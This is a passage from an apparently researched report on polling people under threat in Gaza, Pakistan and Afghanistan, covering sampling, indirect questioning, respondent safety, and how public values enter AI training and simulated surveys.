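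By October 2025, the institute could survey people from places its staff could not enter. PCPSR's *Arab Barometer 9 in Palestine Report III* (2026) describes interviews with 855 Gazans in 33 counting areas and 47 shelters. Quotas ensured that the sample represented areas that the war had destroyed or that Israeli troops held. In August 2026, interviewers again met people from Rafah and other Israeli-held areas in shelters, according to PSR's *Public Opinion Poll No (97)* (2026). That poll's stated margin of error of 3.5 points covers all 1,270 respondents in Gaza and the West Bank. For the 440 Gazans alone, it would be 4.7 points by the formula for a simple random sample.

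This method assumes that the list of shelters and camps is complete and recent, which is difficult to achieve when people keep moving. In the October 2025 survey, 85 percent of Gazans said they had been displaced at least once, and 70 percent of those had been displaced three times or more. The method also assumes that people who fled an area think like those who stayed. Their views may differ if those who stayed were too poor or ill to travel, or had less reason to fear whoever controlled the area.

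Conditions can also change during fieldwork. A ceasefire began two days into the October 2025 survey. Just before it, little more than a third of respondents said they had eaten every day of the previous week. On the sixth and seventh days of the ceasefire, 59 percent said so. The figure for the whole survey period, 47 percent, is accurate as an average but does not describe conditions well at either time.

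Researchers could have used this method with the people whom the 2014 offensive drove out of North Waziristan. A random sample of the camps and neighbourhoods where they settled would have tested support for the drones much better than Shah's referrals did. Female interviewers might also have reached women there whom they could not visit at home, although families could still have refused.

### Telephones

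People keep their phone numbers when they move, so phone surveys suit those who are repeatedly displaced. These surveys also keep interviewers away from the fighting, but they rely on the assumption that people with a working phone think like similar people without one.

*Public Opinion Poll* (2024), by the Palestinian research firm Arab World for Research and Development (AWRAD), contains 538 telephone interviews from all five governorates of Gaza. AWRAD tried to call back people it had interviewed in May 2024, which can show whether the same individuals changed their minds, and filled the remaining places from its own panel of Gazans. The stated margin of error, 4.2 points, applies to a simple random sample of 538, but a panel of people who have already agreed to take calls is not a random sample of Gaza. AWRAD did not weight the answers. Its *Palestinian Public Opinion Poll* (2024), conducted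 that October, combined telephone calls with visits, which gave people without a phone some chance of selection.

Telephone polls can miss many people because they have no service. In October 2025, only 45 percent of Gazans told PCPSR that they had internet or mobile service where they were living. Some of the others could presumably walk to a place with a signal. If none could, even a unanimous telephone poll would show agreement among only 45 percent of the population.

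The International Committee of the Red Cross had a similar problem in South Sudan during its survey for *People on War* (2016), which covered 17,762 people in 16 countries, ten of them affected by armed conflict. In South Sudan, interviewers telephoned 800 people, all in the capital, Juba. Thirty-one percent said combatants should attack both enemy fighters and civilians to weaken the enemy, about twice the share in any other country. This appears in the results by country as the figure for South Sudan, but it describes only people with telephones in one city. Villagers may have thought quite differently.

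### Chains of referral

The ICRC's contractors could not work in Syria, so they interviewed 800 Syrians in Lebanon, whom they found through chains of referrals, as Shah did in Pakistan. The ICRC lists this sample's coverage as "national", but Syrians who had stayed in Syria could not be selected, nor could refugees in Lebanon whom nobody in the chains knew. Refugees' views of the war may also differ from those of people who stayed, since the decision to leave can depend on which side someone fears.

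Respondent-driven sampling tries to correct the bias in such chains. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn devised it in the 1990s to study drug users, who do not appear on any list either. Researchers give each of the first participants a few coupons to pass on to others in the group, and those who join get coupons of their own. The chain therefore moves further from the people the researchers already knew. The limit on coupons stops one popular person from filling the sample with friends.

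Researchers also ask each participant how many other members of the group they know. Someone who knows more members is more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers weight each answer by 1/*d*, where *d* is the number the participant reports. Estimated support is the sum of the supporters' weights divided by the sum of all participants' weights.

In an invented example, 60 supporters of the strikes know 30 group members each, and 40 opponents know 10 each. Unweighted support is 60 percent. If each person is weighted by one divided by the number of members they know, the supporters' weights total 60/30, or 2, and the opponents' total 40/10, or 4, so estimated support is 2/6, or 33 percent. Shah recruited by referral but made no such correction. The interviewees were probably among the best-connected people in North Waziristan, so if well-connected people liked the drones more than others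 did, the correction would have lowered the 79 percent support.

The weights give accurate estimates only if participants count their acquaintances correctly and recruit among them more or less at random, and only if a chain of acquaintance links the whole group. In a civil war, supporters of rival factions may have no links to each other, and people may pass coupons only to neighbours who share their politics. Weighting by number of acquaintances can't correct for that. The method also produces a record of who recruited whom, and where militants kill suspected spies, participants could be killed if anyone seized it.

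### Satellite images and weights

If a census is too old to use, pollsters can build a new sampling frame from satellite images. They divide a map into squares, count the buildings or tents in each, and estimate how many people live there. They then choose squares at random, with each square's chance of selection proportional to its estimated population. Satellite images would have shown camps in Pakistan that did not exist in 1998.

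Counting roofs gives only a rough estimate of how many people live in an area, because an undamaged house may be empty and a single tent may shelter three families. Pollsters therefore need recent images, and they must either assume that the number of people per building is similar across the region or visit enough places to find out where it differs. Interviewers must also reach the chosen squares, and in FATA a stranger walking through a village with a satellite map would have looked like someone choosing targets.

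Pollsters can weight answers to correct for underrepresented groups. In the 2010 poll, women were 36.5 percent of respondents. If women were half the population, each woman's answer would count as 50/36.5, or about 1.4 answers, and each man's as about 0.8. This would balance the sexes, but the poll would still include no women living in North or South Waziristan. Pollsters who weight the answers this way must assume that women in North Waziristan thought like women in calmer agencies, which is doubtful because only some of them lived under frequent strikes.

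PSR used weights in Gaza as well. In March 2024 it interviewed 750 Gazans, nearly twice its usual number, because nobody knew exactly how the population was distributed. It then gave their answers less weight so that Gaza would not be overrepresented relative to the West Bank. PSR also enlarged its Gaza sample for the next poll. The extra interviews reduced random sampling error, but PSR couldn't use them to find out how many people lived in places it did not visit.

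Using one region to stand in for another is riskier still. PCPSR's *Arab Barometer 9 in Palestine Report II* (2026) found differences of up to 43 points between Gazans and West Bankers, the largest being on whether they viewed the United Arab Emirates favourably. Half of Gazans would accept Arab states normalising relations with Israel if it recognised a Palestinian state on the 1967 borders, compared with 28 percent of West Bankers. The direction of a difference is also easy to guess wrongly. When asked to describe the war, 33 percent of Gazans chose "genocide", compared with 61 percent of West Bankers, though an outsider might expect the reverse. Part of this gap arose because more Gazans chose "all of the above".

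The safest course is to describe a result by the people it covers, as the Pew Research Center mostly did in 2026. Its report *Israelis, Palestinians, Americans See War in Iran Differently* (2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with 1,038 people in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, but none in Gaza. The charts label the figures "W. Bank/E. Jerusalem", though the title refers to Palestinians. Fifty-five percent said that Israel was not doing enough to avoid civilian casualties in the war on Iran. If Gaza has about two fifths of the population of the Palestinian territories, the share of all Palestinians there who held that view could be anywhere from 33 to 73 percent. Few people would expect Gazans to think well of Israel's care for civilians, but the survey has no data on their views. The large national survey of Pakistanis in 2013, which excluded FATA, has the same limitation.

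### The dispute over the Gaza polls

A good sample is of little use if somebody changes the answers. On 29 August 2024, the Israeli army published documents that it said came from Hamas's security service in Gaza. The documents listed "actual" results from PSR's March poll beside falsified ones that showed more support for Hamas. The army said that nothing in the documents indicated that PSR had collaborated, according to Ynetnews' *Hamas fudges opinion polls to hide diminishing support, IDF says*.

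PSR's director, Khalil Shikaki, said at first that there was no way to know whether Hamas had supplied false information. Arab News' *Palestinian poll finds big drop in support for Oct 7 attack* (2024) reports that PSR then examined its data and found none of the inconsistencies that arbitrary changes would leave, and that a review of its quality controls "convinced us that no data manipulation took place". PSR had an interest in clearing itself, but it also had access to the original records.

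Abo Marq argues that the Israeli army probably forged the documents, but neither side's case is conclusive. The best evidence for forgery is that, for one question, the column of supposedly falsified Gaza results contains PSR's published figures for Gaza and the West Bank combined. A forger could have copied the wrong column, but so could a Hamas official if the document was written after PSR published its results. Abo Marq also objects that some columns add up to 99.62 or 101 percent. This is weak evidence, because genuine documents also contain rounding and careless arithmetic.

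Other polls don't settle whether the Gaza data were falsified. Wertman (2024), in *What Do Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank Really Think*, used PSR's results for the West Bank, where nobody alleged falsification. This avoids the disputed data, but the two populations differ too much for it to be a good way to find out what Gazans thought. PSR found in June 2024 that 57 percent of Gazans called Hamas's decision to attack on 7 October 2023 correct, but by September 57 percent called it incorrect. A defender of PSR could say that Hamas would never have allowed the September result if it had been tampering with the data, while a critic could say that publicity had stopped the tampering.

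PSR's interviewers now enter answers on a tablet or phone, which sends each completed interview straight to a server that only PSR's researchers can open. PSR says that this leaves "no way for anyone to intercept or manipulate the collected data". It makes later tampering much harder, but it can't prevent someone from pressuring an interviewer or a respondent beforehand. Khatib (2024), in *About the new poll on Palestinian public opinion*, argues that face-to-face polls cannot accurately measure Gazans' beliefs during a war, and that interviews with 750 people will never reveal them. A sample of 750 is large enough, since a truly random sample of that size has a margin of error of under four percentage points. Khatib's argument is much stronger if it concerns who could be reached and whether they felt able to speak.

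An election would have provided an independent check on the polls, at least for party support. In August 2026, PSR put Fatah at 32 percent and Hamas at 29 percent among likely voters, with legislative elections due on 28 November. But Shehadi (2026) reports in *Palestinians blame leadership rather than Israel for postponed elections* that the vote, which would have been the first general election in 20 years, did not go ahead as planned.

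Even without an election, outsiders can look for signs of error in the interviews. AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* describes how critics reanalysed the public data from a survey of deaths in Gaza and reported anomalies in particular interviewers' work and departures from the stated sampling method. Whether or not the critics are right, they could check the survey only because its team had released the data. Pollsters in other wars could also release their data, with names and exact locations removed, and list the places their interviewers failed to reach.

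## How can people answer truthfully and safely under threat?

Even a pollster who reached every household in FATA would have learned only what people were willing to tell a stranger. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real view, and pointed out that this behavior can sustain itself. If everyone hides the same opinion, each person believes that hardly anyone shares it, and so has another reason to keep quiet.

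### Whom did people have to please?

People in FATA had at least three audiences to worry about. Fear of the militants gave them a reason to condemn the strikes, but either answer was risky with the army. Condemning the strikes could make them look like Taliban sympathisers, and supporting them could make them look disloyal to a government that condemned the strikes in public.

People may adjust their answers to suit whoever paid for the survey. Foreign forces and aid organisations spent billions of dollars trying to win Afghans over, and Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, warn that people who think aid depends on their answers have a reason to shade them. Neighbours and relatives could also influence answers. In their survey of Afghan villages, an average of three people besides the interviewer were present at each interview, so a man who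 trusted the interviewer might still give the answer his cousin expected.

Fear may have kept some respondents to the 2010 poll in FATA from answering. According to the New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow, 13.9 percent gave no opinion of the Pakistani Taliban, and 34.7 percent gave none of the militant leader Siraj Haqqani, though some had probably never heard of him. When asked whether Pakistan's military should launch its own drone strikes, 14.6 percent refused to answer or said they didn't know, compared with 3.1 percent when asked about American strikes.

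A low refusal rate on questions about American drones is poor evidence of honesty. People may have felt free to talk, but few would refuse a question that had one obviously safe answer, and condemning American strikes offended neither the Taliban nor Pakistan's government.

### How many supporters would have had to lie?

Suppose a share *t* of residents supported the strikes, a share *h* of those supporters hid it, and nobody pretended to support them. The poll would record support of *s* = *t* × (1 − *h*), so *h* = 1 − *s*/*t*. The poll recorded 21.5 percent support. If true support was 50 percent, 57 percent of supporters must have hidden their view. If it was 79 percent, as among Shah's interviewees, 73 percent must have hidden it.

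If some opponents also lied about their view, more supporters would have had to hide theirs for the result to be reversed. For example, if one in ten opponents claimed to support the strikes because they feared the army, true support would reach one half only if 67 percent of supporters had hidden their view.

Other answers in the poll suggest that fear of the militants was not that strong. More than two thirds of respondents opposed the presence of Pakistani Taliban fighters in FATA, and about as many wanted the Pakistani military to pursue the militants. Militants could have killed someone for expressing either opinion, so people too frightened to support a drone strike would presumably have hidden these opinions too.

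Fear of the army is harder to rule out. A resident who repeated the government's public position would have condemned the Taliban, praised the army and opposed American strikes, which is what most respondents did. Nobody refused to give an opinion of the army, and 83 percent viewed it favourably. Still, a third viewed the political agent, the official who ran their agency with sweeping powers, unfavourably, so many people were willing to criticise authority. Fear probably did not reverse the overall result, but it could easily have shifted it by ten points.

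### Three ways to hide an answer

*Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Imai, Blair and Lyall, 2013) groups indirect questioning methods into those that combine several answers, those that add randomness, and those that attach a group's name to some other proposal.

In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. The pollster randomly splits them into two groups and reads one group four ordinary statements, such as "The government should build more roads." The other group hears the same four plus "The United States should continue its drone strikes." If the average counts are 2.10 for the short list and 2.45 for the long one, the estimated share who support the strikes is 2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35, or 35 percent.

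This protection makes the estimate much less precise, because opinions about roads add noise to the result. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of σ in the counts, the margin of error is 1.96 × σ × √(2/*n*). For 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, that is about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. Matching the direct question's margin would take about 16,000 people.

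*Sensitive Questions, Truthful Answers* explains that list experiments can remove the incentive to misreport, but that the usual comparison of averages gives little information about which kinds of people hold the view. It presents a statistical method for relating the hidden answer to several characteristics at once, and field-tests it in Lebanon.

A list experiment works only if people count honestly and the extra statement does not change their answers to the others. Someone who agrees with all five statements would reveal their support for the strikes by saying "five", so they may say "four" instead. Pollsters try to avoid this by including statements that few people would accept together. Finding such statements might have been difficult in FATA, where majorities in 2010 said several incompatible plans for the region were important.

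In randomised response, the respondent rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. On a 1 they say "yes" whatever they think, on a 6 they say "no", and on any other number they answer truthfully. If a share *p* supports the strikes, the share who say "yes" is 1/6 + (4/6) × *p*. If 40 percent say "yes", then *p* = (0.40 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.35. With 1,000 respondents the margin of error is about 4.6 points, much smaller than for the list.

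However, the die only partly protects respondents. Supporters of the strikes say "yes" five times in six, and opponents once in six. If 35 percent of people support the strikes, 73 percent of those who say "yes" are supporters. That leaves real doubt about any one person, but it may not deter militants who kill on suspicion.

Respondents also have to follow the instructions. Someone who opposes the strikes and rolls a 1 must say aloud that they support them, perhaps in front of the neighbours. If half the people who roll a 1 say "no" instead, true support of 35 percent will appear as 22.5 percent. The procedure may also confuse people who have never been to school, and some Muslims associate dice with gambling. Drawing coloured beads from a bag would avoid the association with gambling, but the procedure might still be confusing.

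In an endorsement experiment, some respondents, chosen at random, rate a policy, while others rate the same policy after hearing that, say, the Taliban support it. If the endorsement lowers the average rating, people probably dislike the Taliban. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, notes that such designs are useful in sensitive settings because respondents don't have to say whether they support a controversial group. However, the experiment measures how much the endorsement changes the ratings, not what percentage of people support the group.

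### The experiment in Pakistan

Blair, Fair and colleagues surveyed 6,000 adults in Pakistan's four main provinces in spring 2009 for *Poverty and Support for Militant Politics*. They asked about four policies: polio vaccination, reform of the Frontier Crimes Regulation, the border with Afghanistan, and a requirement that religious schools teach maths and science. Half the respondents rated the policies without further information, while the other half were told that a militant group supported each one. The groups were the Afghan Taliban, al-Qaeda, militants fighting in Kashmir and sectarian militants, and the researchers randomly varied which group went with which policy.

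Each group's endorsement slightly lowered support. On a scale of 0 to 100, the drop was 1.5 points for the Afghan Taliban, 1.1 for the Kashmir militants, 1.0 for al-Qaeda and 0.8 for the sectarian groups, though the last drop could be due to chance. Poor people disliked the militants more than middle-income people did, and the urban poor in violent districts disliked them most. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide strong feelings in part of the population.

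The policies had to be familiar enough for people to rate, but not so important to them that a militant's endorsement could not change their ratings. The researchers chose them after testing questions on 200 people in three cities. A topic would not work if nearly everyone had a fixed opinion on it, as many Americans do on abortion.

At most 7.6 percent of respondents gave no answer to an endorsement question, while 22 percent gave no answer to a direct question about al-Qaeda. But the direct question may have been harder to answer, because it asked what effect al-Qaeda's actions had on its cause. Blair and colleagues also acknowledge that a higher response rate doesn't prove the answers are honest. Their sample excluded FATA, so it cannot show what people there thought of the militants or the drones.

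### The experiment in Afghanistan

Lyall and colleagues worked much closer to the fighting. In January and February 2011, Afghan interviewers questioned 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mostly Pashtun provinces. The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the foreign coalition fighting the Taliban, estimated that the government or its local allies controlled only three of the 21 districts surveyed.

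The researchers found four reforms that both the Taliban and ISAF had publicly endorsed, including prison reform and direct elections to district councils. A third of the men heard each proposal with no name attached, a third heard that it came from the Taliban, and a third heard that it came from "foreign forces". In the statistical model, a man's readiness to agree depended on *x* + *s*, where *x* was how much he favored reform in general and *s* was his support for the group named. For men who heard no name, *s* was zero, so the researchers could estimate *s* for the others by comparing their answers with those of this group.

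Men who said that ISAF had harmed them or their families supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, but men who said the Taliban had harmed them did not support ISAF more. This asymmetry was 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.81, so its size is very uncertain. The journal version of the study, published under the same title (Lyall, Blair and Imai 2013), reported the same pattern.

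The direction of cause is also uncertain because the harm was not randomly assigned. Some people blamed ISAF for casualties from Taliban bombs because they thought its presence had attracted the attacks. Men who already hated ISAF may have been more likely to report that it had harmed them, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of the harm.

The result can be consistent with Shah's interviews, in which people who had suffered under the Taliban welcomed American missiles. An endorsement experiment measures feelings about a group, and someone can want a foreign army to kill his enemy but still reject its ideas about prisons. Shah's interviewees did not claim to like the United States.

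Compensation seemed to matter. Harm by ISAF made almost no difference to men's support for either side if ISAF had approached them afterward, which respondents understood to mean paying compensation. However, ISAF had approached only 16 percent of those who said it had harmed them, and it tended to return to places where it expected a friendly reception. The Taliban had approached more than 60 percent of those who said it had harmed them.

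*Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Blair, Imai and Lyall, 2014) gives statistical tests for whether the two designs agree and a way to combine their data. It uses a survey in Afghanistan to show that the two designs can lead to similar conclusions when researchers plan and analyse them carefully. A list experiment can fail if people miscount, and an endorsement experiment can fail if they don't care about the policy. These errors are unlikely to distort both results in the same way, so agreement between the designs is encouraging. But both can fail at once if people think the interviewer is a spy.

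### Would these designs work for drone strikes?

Nobody seems to have published a list, randomised response or endorsement experiment on support for drone strikes in Pakistan. The surveys in FATA and Pew's national polls all asked people directly, so no one has properly tested Taj's claim that fear distorted the answers.

An endorsement experiment would have been a poor test of support for the strikes. It could show what people thought of the CIA or the Taliban, but in 2010 many residents who rejected the American military still accepted the use of force. A list experiment could have included the strikes themselves as an item. With 1,000 respondents, its margin of error would have been 12 points, small enough to distinguish the 21.5 percent support in the direct poll from the 50 percent needed to reverse the result. But it could not have measured opinion in North Waziristan precisely. If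 a tenth of the respondents lived there, each group would have had about 50 people and the margin would have been 39 points.

Some questions about war don't need such a design. Trial interviews in the places concerned are a better way to learn what people fear than guessing from outside. Lyall and colleagues expected questions about harm to be too sensitive to ask directly, but found in trial interviews that people were eager to describe what had happened to them. In the full survey, no more than 2 percent declined to say whether either side had harmed them. But asking how much compensation they had received was too sensitive, so interviewers asked only whether anyone had "approached" the family.

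### The danger of taking part

Even when an indirect design hides what a respondent thinks, others can still see that a stranger came to the house. In Waziristan, the drone campaign made such visits more dangerous. Butt quotes the journalist Steve Coll's account of how the strikes led militants to hunt for informers, and adds that the Taliban tortured local elders into confessing that they spied for the CIA. Telling such accusers "I only gave a number" would give a respondent very little protection, even if it were true.

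Interviewers face danger too. During the Afghan survey, Taliban fighters in Kunar province pulled a clean-shaven interviewer from his car and blackened his face with motor oil as a mark of sin. In Uruzgan, a roadside bomb wounded a district manager the day after he sent the last completed questionnaires to Kabul. To reduce such risks, the survey firm hired local people and negotiated access with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. These steps probably kept interviewers safer, but the negotiations also revealed to armed men which villages the researchers would visit. The researchers asked people how often they encountered foreign forces but, for security reasons, did not ask the same about the Taliban.

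Indirect questions also require larger samples, which expose more people to danger. Suppose that being seen with an interviewer carries a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed. A direct poll of 1,000 people would cause 0.1 expected deaths. A list experiment with the same precision would need 16,000 people and, at the same risk per interview, cause 1.6. Indirect questions would have to make each interview 16 times safer to keep expected deaths at 0.1. It would often be better to accept a smaller, less precise survey.

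### What others could do with the answers

The danger can last long after the interview. In 2010, CAMP's interviewers recorded each person's sex, age, schooling, income, tribe and sect, and held about eight interviews in each village. Someone who knew a village could probably identify most of its respondents from their sex, age and schooling alone. Eight of the tribal names in the published totals have only one respondent each. The file of individual answers would reveal what those eight people said, though the totals don't. Supervisors also checked some interviews by telephone, so they had to keep respondents' numbers for a while.

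The Afghan researchers hid individual answers from bystanders, but they used the whole data set to estimate support for the Taliban and ISAF in each village and published the results on a map. They estimated that 162 villages leaned towards the Taliban and 42 towards ISAF. The map was valuable research because opinion varied greatly within a single province. With village names attached, the same data could help an army decide where to search for militants, or help the Taliban find villages to punish. There is no sign that anyone used it this way, but respondents could not have stopped them.

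Phones add to the problem because networks record roughly where a call took place, and survey apps can store exact coordinates. A voice recording can identify someone even if nobody writes down a name, since software can compare it with other recordings. A system like Maven could make such records much more useful for targeting than paper forms were in 2010. AI systems that interview people or let them type their views can create the same records automatically.

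Respondents may reasonably care who funds a study. The research office of the US Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security helped fund the endorsement experiment in Pakistan. That doesn't make the research an intelligence operation, and its findings contradicted a common assumption in Washington about poverty and militancy. But someone who agrees to discuss polio vaccination may not expect an air force to be interested in the answers. Telling respondents about such a sponsor could endanger them if others overheard, while concealing it would withhold information they need in order to consent. If neither course is acceptable, the project needs a different sponsor.

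### Consent from people who depend on aid

A displaced family may agree to an interview because they think they will lose food if they refuse. The interviewer can say that participation is voluntary, but the family has little reason to believe this if the interviewer arrives in the aid agency's car and writes down their registration number. Dependence on aid can also distort answers, because people may praise the agency or exaggerate their needs.

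Aid agencies could use separate staff for surveys, hold interviews after people have received their aid, and never learn who refused. They could also track the refusal rate, because if nobody ever declines, people may not believe that they can. In the 2010 poll in FATA, some people refused, and 84.5 percent of those who took part said they would be willing to do so again. They may have said this because the interview hadn't frightened them, or because they didn't want to tell the interviewer that it had.

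### Workable safeguards

Most useful precautions involve collecting less information and keeping it for less time.

- Interviewers should ask about practices, such as how long to wait before a second strike, and never ask who the local militants are or where they sleep.
- They should not record names, voices or exact coordinates. If they need a phone number to check that an interview took place, they should store it apart from the answers and delete it after the check.
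- Devices should send completed interviews straight to a secure server, as PSR's do in Gaza, and then erase their own copies, so that nobody can read them at a roadblock.
- Researchers should publish results only for areas large enough that a figure does not point to a village or clan.
- The contract should bar the sponsor, and any armed force, from seeing individual answers. Researchers should also store the data where neither side in the war can easily seize it or obtain a court order for it.
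- Local staff should be able to cancel a visit without losing pay.

Some of these measures make fraud harder to catch. Supervisors can't call respondents back if they never took their numbers, and outside statisticians can't examine unreleased data. Supervisors can sit in on more interviews instead, although that puts another stranger in the house. Statisticians could examine the full file on a secure computer that prevents copying. Removing names before a public release is not enough to protect respondents when a village has only eight of them.

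### When not to ask

Researchers should not survey people under threat when the answers can't affect any decision. If an army has already decided to use a targeting system and will not change its rules, a survey endangers residents only to give the army a figure to quote. Before fieldwork begins, whoever commissions the survey should be able to name a decision that the answers could change.

Survey teams should also stay away if armed groups are punishing people for talking to outsiders, or if they can't keep the answers from someone who might use them to choose targets. During the Afghan survey, many men in Now Zad district refused to answer because a military operation was under way and the Taliban had not left. Most of the men there still answered, which the researchers considered remarkable. But a team that sees refusals rise during a battle should treat that as a reason to leave.

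Not asking residents can also hurt them, because commanders will then guess what they want or claim to know. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for safer sources. They can interview people who have moved out of reach of the fighting, provided that this does not endanger relatives at home, and they can study existing complaints and testimony. They can also wait, since a question that is deadly to answer during an offensive may be safe a year later. Where none of this is possible, the people who run the system should say that they don't know what residents want.

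## Whose values have been collected for AI, and can a model stand in for the rest?

When nobody can safely question the residents of a war zone, developers can use values that companies and researchers have already gathered from other people, or they can have a language model predict what the residents would say. Prediction is especially tempting in a war because a simulated interview endangers nobody.

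### How people's judgements enter a model

A language model first learns to continue almost any kind of writing by training on a huge body of text. Developers then use human judgements to make some kinds of answer more likely. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps.

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)), where *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are the two scores.
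3. They adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Each answer usually gets one score for everybody, so this method also combines people's views. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the nearest open clinic. Answer A asks for the person's exact location, and answer B lists the clinics without asking. Of 100 raters, 95 live in peaceful countries, and 76 of those prefer A because it is more convenient. The other five live under surveillance and all prefer B. Answer A wins 76 to 24, and its score ends up 1.15 higher than B's. Without those five raters, it would have been 1.39 higher. Their votes narrow the gap, but training still pushes the chatbot to ask everyone for their location, including people in a war.

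Developers can also train a model on written principles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and revises it, and developers train the model on the revisions. A model then judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and its choices replace many of the human ratings. With this method, people's influence depends mostly on who writes the principles.

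Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, point out that the people who supply ratings are often crowdworkers with little influence over how developers define the values. A rater can choose between two options but can't say that a clinic's address should not be in the system.

### Who has taken part

Several projects have tried to collect values from a wider group of people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained a model on the result and called the project Collective Constitutional AI. A survey company recruited the participants to resemble the American population, so nobody living in a foreign war zone could join.

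The PRISM dataset (2024) reached further, with 1,500 participants who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies and at the time accepted only residents of a list of mostly rich countries. The conversations took place in late 2023, during the first months of the Gaza war, when the list included Israel but not the Palestinian territories.

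OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out ways of consulting the public. Each team found its own participants. One team used collective dialogues, a format that some of the same researchers later used with Israelis and Palestinians.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested prompts, and compared their rankings with its own rules for its models. A panel of that size might include a few people who live near a war, but far too few to show what people in any one town value. The same year, researchers at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, France, India and Italy, and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. This suggests that training on ratings loses some of the variety in people's preferences, even in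 countries where the raters live. People in Gaza or Sudan could not have taken part in the survey.

Local projects let participants shape the questions as well as answer them. For *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), 30 community organisations in Montréal spent two years helping to build a dataset about public spaces. They contributed 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria, and the dataset contains 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. Mushkani used these comparisons to adjust an image generator. When residents compared its images with the original model's 2,100 times, they preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and had no preference 1,100 times. Mushkani treats the undecided answers, which a method that forced residents to pick a winner would have hidden, as a finding that planners should discuss.

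Two years of meetings would have been impossible in North Waziristan, though an aid agency could try a shorter version in a settled camp. Recruitment in peaceful places can be narrow too. Arzberger and colleagues held four workshops with 12 researchers they knew through academic networks. Some said they would stop using a model if it behaved badly. People who live under a targeting system can't do that, because they aren't the ones using it.

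### What nine publics think of military AI

None of those projects was about weapons. The closest evidence on military uses comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

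| | AI supplies analysis | AI makes recommendations or suggestions | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

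In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and rated the system that kills without human intervention lowest. Even so, its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system on a battlefield, so these ratings may not apply to offensive weapons.

The best predictor of support was how good people thought AI was for society. Each extra point on that seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, other things being equal. Each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force, was associated with 0.17 more. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, contrary to the researchers' prediction. One possible reason is that they don't want their own country to be without a technology they consider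 dangerous.

Moral opposition to machines that make life-and-death decisions predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon, but it did not predict support across the six uses taken together. Jungherr and colleagues think the link would probably have been stronger if the question had described an offensive weapon. All these results are associations from a single survey, so they can't show that better experiences with chatbots would make people favour military AI.

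Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, but this does not show that the results would hold in Gaza or Iran. In January 2026, residents of the nine countries surveyed were not living under AI-assisted strikes. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, and it did not cover Gaza, Iran or Somalia. It did include the United States, whose forces used Maven against Iran the following month. The sample therefore includes people whose own military uses these systems, but not the people it targets with them.

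The questions are also written from the army's point of view. They mention enemy units and supply routes, but not houses, neighbours or mistaken identities. Someone in Minab might approve of AI that identifies targets for air strikes and still want to know how old its maps are. Because the questions leave out such dangers, answers from Finland or Taiwan can't show how people weigh them.

Pollsters could ask better questions of people who live with these systems. PSR's wartime polls show that fieldwork in Gaza is possible, at least in some places and with safeguards for threatened respondents. But residents usually can't tell from the ruins of a building whether software proposed the target, so a useful survey would ask about things they can judge, such as how certain an army should be before it fires at a home, and whether it may collect their phone records to become more certain.

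### How a simulated survey works

Researchers call the simulated alternative silicon sampling. They write a short profile of an imaginary or real respondent, such as a 45-year-old married woman who lives in a village and left school at 12. They give a language model the profile and a survey question, record the answer, and repeat this for thousands of profiles in the same proportions as the population. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recounts that the idea became popular when Argyle and colleagues used it to reproduce broad patterns in American political surveys.

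The most impressive evidence comes from a study of survey experiments, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate the participants in 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as people's forecasts. So a model can be good at predicting which of two messages will have a larger effect on Americans.

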